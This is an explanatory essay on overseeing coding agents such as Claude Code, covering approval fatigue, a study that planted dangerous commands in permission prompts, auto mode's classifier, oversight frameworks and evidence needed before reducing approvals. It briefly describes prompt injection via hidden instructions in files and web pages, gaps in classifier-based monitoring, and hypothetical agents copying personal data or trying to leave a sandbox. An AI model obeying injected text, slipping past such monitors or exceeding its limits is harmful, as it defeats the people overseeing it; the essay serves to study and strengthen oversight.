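Claude Code also stops by itself to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. These questions put a person in the loop at some useful moments, but the agent does not ask when it is confidently wrong. A driverless taxi's requests for remote help have the same limitation.

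Anthropic advises policymakers not to require approval of every action, because doing so would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer. It suggests they ask instead whether people can monitor and intervene effectively. That is a reasonable aim, but an inspector would find it harder to check whether a user is ready to intervene than whether a program stops for approval.

### How much attention approvals get

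The main argument against having people approve everything is *approval fatigue*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve.

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully they review, because most commands are safe and users should approve them. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, which is more informative. A plan is easier to judge than a line of code, and rejecting one can save hours, though many rejections probably reflect users' preferences more than any danger.

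A controlled study gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and the testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, and its performance did not fall as sessions went on.

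The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so those commands seem to have been hard for people too. With the same level of attention from the testers, requiring both auto mode and the tester to approve each command would have raised the number blocked only from 937 to 943. The testers might well have paid more attention, though, if auto mode had spared them the routine prompts.

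The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own work at risk, so a developer protecting a real project may be more careful. The figures also cover only dangerous commands. A full comparison using the error formula for approval steps would also need how often people and the classifier wrongly block safe commands.

Data from real sessions show a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, so the two groups of sessions may have involved different kinds of work.

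Anthropic compared auto mode with approval as people actually practise it, which is the fair comparison for someone deciding whether to change a default. The comparison does not show how well people would do with a few important prompts instead of dozens of trivial ones. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that constant confirmation does not make people safe, but notes that auto mode still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He worries most about *prompt injection*, in which someone hides malicious instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against newer Claude models in auto mode. The testers had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, so attackers who study the newer ones may find better methods.

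By June 2026, about half of those using the command-line version had already avoided some prompts by creating rules that approve certain commands in advance. Some rules allowed any Python program to run, which in practice allows almost anything. Someone who adds such a rule to avoid one irritating prompt is no longer in the loop for thousands of later actions, perhaps without noticing. Auto mode ignores rules this broad.

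### A day of 500 actions

Suppose a developer has an agent that takes 500 actions in a day. If approving each action takes 40 seconds, approving them all takes about 5.6 hours, which leaves little time for other work.

Now suppose that only ten of the actions are irreversible, such as sending an email to customers or changing the live payment system. The developer spends three minutes on each, or half an hour in total. The other 490 go ahead under limits set beforehand. The agent works on a copy of the code, cannot see customers' records, and triggers an alarm if it tries to leave the sandbox.

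Ten is probably an overestimate. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API were irreversible, which would be four in 500, though the bank's work might include more.

The arrangement depends on picking out the right ten actions, and a list of dangerous commands is not enough to do that. Deleting a folder is reversible while a backup exists, but permanent if the agent has already removed the backup. It would be safer for the bank to check what it could restore at the time of each action, and to keep its backups where the agent cannot reach them.

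The developer could also spend half an hour reading a random 30 of the other 490 actions. If 50 of the 490 are faulty, there is about a 96% chance that the sample includes at least one. If only ten are faulty, the chance falls to about 47%. Random checks are good at finding common faults, but finding rare ones takes an alarm, a test of the finished code or several days of checks.

Oversight now takes an hour a day and uses all three forms. The developer is in the loop for ten actions and on the loop for the rest. The bank's managers are in command and decide whether agents are allowed any access to the payment system.

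### What makes monitoring effective

Spending less time on oversight is a gain only if the remaining oversight works. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, measure its effectiveness by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Their framework, which grew out of a 2025 research seminar, sets five preconditions. For the developer at the bank, they might mean the following:

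- *Information availability:* the log shows which files the agent changed, and shows it in time.
- *Information detection:* the developer can notice the one important line among hundreds.
- *Information interpretation:* the developer understands that a strange login is the agent using someone else's password.
- *Oversight capability:* the developer has the authority, skill and willingness to stop the agent.
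- *Intervention feasibility:* a way of stopping it exists, works in this situation and does not cost too much to use.

A failure in any of these can make the others ineffective. For example, a perfect log does not help a developer who needs a manager's permission to stop the agent.

*Willingness*, in that list, deserves more attention than it usually gets. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), on which Gaube and colleagues build, sets four requirements for an effective overseer, which *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists as causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The first two roughly mean being able to change what happens and knowing enough to do so. Self-control and fitting intentions depend on the person's state and motives. A developer who means to check every risky command but clicks "approve" without checking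 when tired in the evening may lack self-control in this sense. One whose bonus depends on finishing quickly may not have fitting intentions, even with a well-designed interface.

Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into three layers. In *real-time* oversight, someone corrects individual outputs before they do harm; in *systemic* oversight, someone studies results over days or weeks and changes the system, the task or the organisation; and in *compliance* oversight, someone enforces laws and contracts. With a software agent, these layers might involve three people, none of them well placed to do the others' work. A developer might stop one bad command, a colleague might notice that the agent breaks the same test every Friday, and a compliance officer might find that it has been copying personal data.

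Adding layers of oversight can make each person less careful. When the researchers applied their framework to a hiring system, they found a risk that two official overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. A developer could similarly rely too much on a classifier, assuming that any command on the screen has already passed a check.

The framework is a way to find such gaps before an accident. The researchers tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis to see whether it was practical, but did not measure whether it prevented harm. They acknowledge that real-time oversight may not be feasible where many agents work together.

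### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Even a well-designed oversight job may get harder the longer someone does it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents produce plans, reasoning and commands faster than anyone can read them, so users take shortcuts. Users also lose skill through lack of practice, as Bainbridge warned plant operators would.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may treat approvals as a sign that an agent has done well and train it accordingly. If tired users approve whatever is short, fluent and confident, training will favour agents that present their work that way, which makes careful review even less likely. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever approval stops being a good measure of whether the action was right.

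Some parts of this argument have more evidence than others. The testers caught fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, which fits the claim about attention. But that decline happened within one session and might disappear after a night's sleep, whereas lost skill would not. The endoscopists found fewer growths when working without AI after they had begun using it, which is closer to lost skill, though other causes may explain their results. Some of the research that Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite concerns quite different tasks, such as writing essays with a language model. Their prediction of a feedback loop is reasonable, but they do not test it.

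The paper proposes remedies for both the companies that develop agents and the organisations that use them. Developers can ask for approval only on decisions that need judgement, group related actions so that users can review them together, and ask users questions at important moments, such as what evidence would change their mind. Organisations can give overseers breaks, rotate them between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. They can also plant known errors, which the paper calls *canaries*, to check whether overseers still catch them. Nobody should oversee an agent if they benefit from approving its work.

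Breaks, rotation and planted errors look the most promising because, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi observe, they do not depend on the overseer's judgement at that moment. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that users record their own view before seeing the agent's, but this did not help the physicians in the heart-sound experiment.

An organisation could also track whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as much. But a manager might use the same data to judge employees, who could respond by leaving each prompt open for a minute before clicking. Users may also dislike an agent that makes them think harder, so a company that offers one risks losing them to a competitor that doesn't.

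One of the three opposing views the paper answers is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. The paper argues that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for users to catch up. Anthropic's usage data show that people do adapt, by approving less and interrupting more, but it is unknown whether this makes them better overseers.

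Others think better tools will solve the problem. The paper partly agrees, but argues that explanations and logs rely on the same attention that long use of agents reduces, and that no interface can fix exhaustion or a lack of expertise. The auto mode result supports a stronger version of the case for tools, in which a tool does the routine checks itself instead of helping a person do them. People would still have to deal with whatever the tool misses, and the testers caught hardly any of that. They would also get less practice. Now that auto mode is the default, new users may skip the stage in which earlier users approved actions one by one and learned what the agent tends to get wrong.

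The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once developers have reliably aligned AI systems with what people want. The paper replies that nobody has shown this can be done, that laws require oversight now, and that an agent serving users with conflicting needs will sometimes fail one of them. It adds that training on people's preferences cannot replace oversight if those people prefer answers that make them less careful. The newest models are also becoming harder to monitor, so it is risky to plan on needing less oversight soon.

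### Moving from approval to monitoring

A common plan is to start with a human in the loop and move to a human on the loop as trust grows. This lets an organisation learn about a system while mistakes are still easy to stop. But trust can grow without good reason. An agent may go months without a known incident because it is reliable, or because nobody has checked its work closely.

Not every system has to make the move, either. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields such as banking, defence and aviation. They propose that an agent's authority should match the organisation's ability to check its work, contain its mistakes and oversee it, because too much authority is dangerous and too little causes needless delay. This differs from the usual view that organisations advance in stages towards more autonomy,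 and they offer it as a hypothesis for others to test. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* similarly argues that developers can decide how autonomous an agent should be, however capable it is. A bank could therefore keep requiring human approval for large changes to its payment system indefinitely, even with an excellent agent.

If an organisation does want to move, it needs more evidence than most people would expect. Suppose an agent makes a serious error in one action out of 100. It still has about a 5% chance of completing 300 actions without one. To be reasonably confident that the true rate is below *p*, reviewers need to see about

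3 / *p*

actions in a row with no serious error. For a rate below 1 in 1,000, that means about 3,000 actions, or six days' work for the bank's agent.

This assumes that the reviewers notice every error. If they notice only 13.6%, as the testers did, they need to review about 22,000 actions without finding an error, which would take 44 working days. A record of approvals is therefore worth little until the organisation has measured how well its approvers catch mistakes, which it can do by planting errors.

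The irreversible actions take longest because the agent performs only ten a day. Even perfect reviewers would need 300 working days to see 3,000 of them. An organisation usually has the least evidence about the actions where it needs evidence most, which is a good reason to move those actions last, if at all.

It therefore makes sense to move one kind of action at a time. The bank might stop approving changes to test files in the first month and changes to internal tools in the third, and go on approving emails to customers. Before each move, it should be able to show that:

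- the agent's serious errors are rare enough for this kind of action, counting only cases that someone checked properly;
- people have noticed and stopped planted faults before the harm would have occurred, using the controls they will really have;
- staff have restored the system after a mistake, and have not merely assumed that they could;
- the agent has stayed within its limits when testers tried to make it break them.

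There may also be a case for dropping an approval step if approvers catch almost nothing, since removing them would lose little protection. But the actions they were approving would be just as risky, so the bank would need to put something better in place, such as a classifier or tighter limits. Anthropic changed Claude Code's default based on this kind of comparison, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

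Whoever has the power to set the system's purpose and limits should make the decision, rather than leaving it to the developer alone, who would save five hours a day. They should also treat the evidence as out of date when a supplier replaces the model, because the new model may make different mistakes, even if it makes fewer overall.

They also need to decide in advance what would bring back manual approval. Claude Code, for example, returns to it after its classifier blocks three actions in a row. But a run of harmful actions that the classifier allows would never trigger this rule. The bank also needs a trigger that doesn't depend on the classifier, such as a planted error that nobody caught, a failed restoration or a customer complaint.
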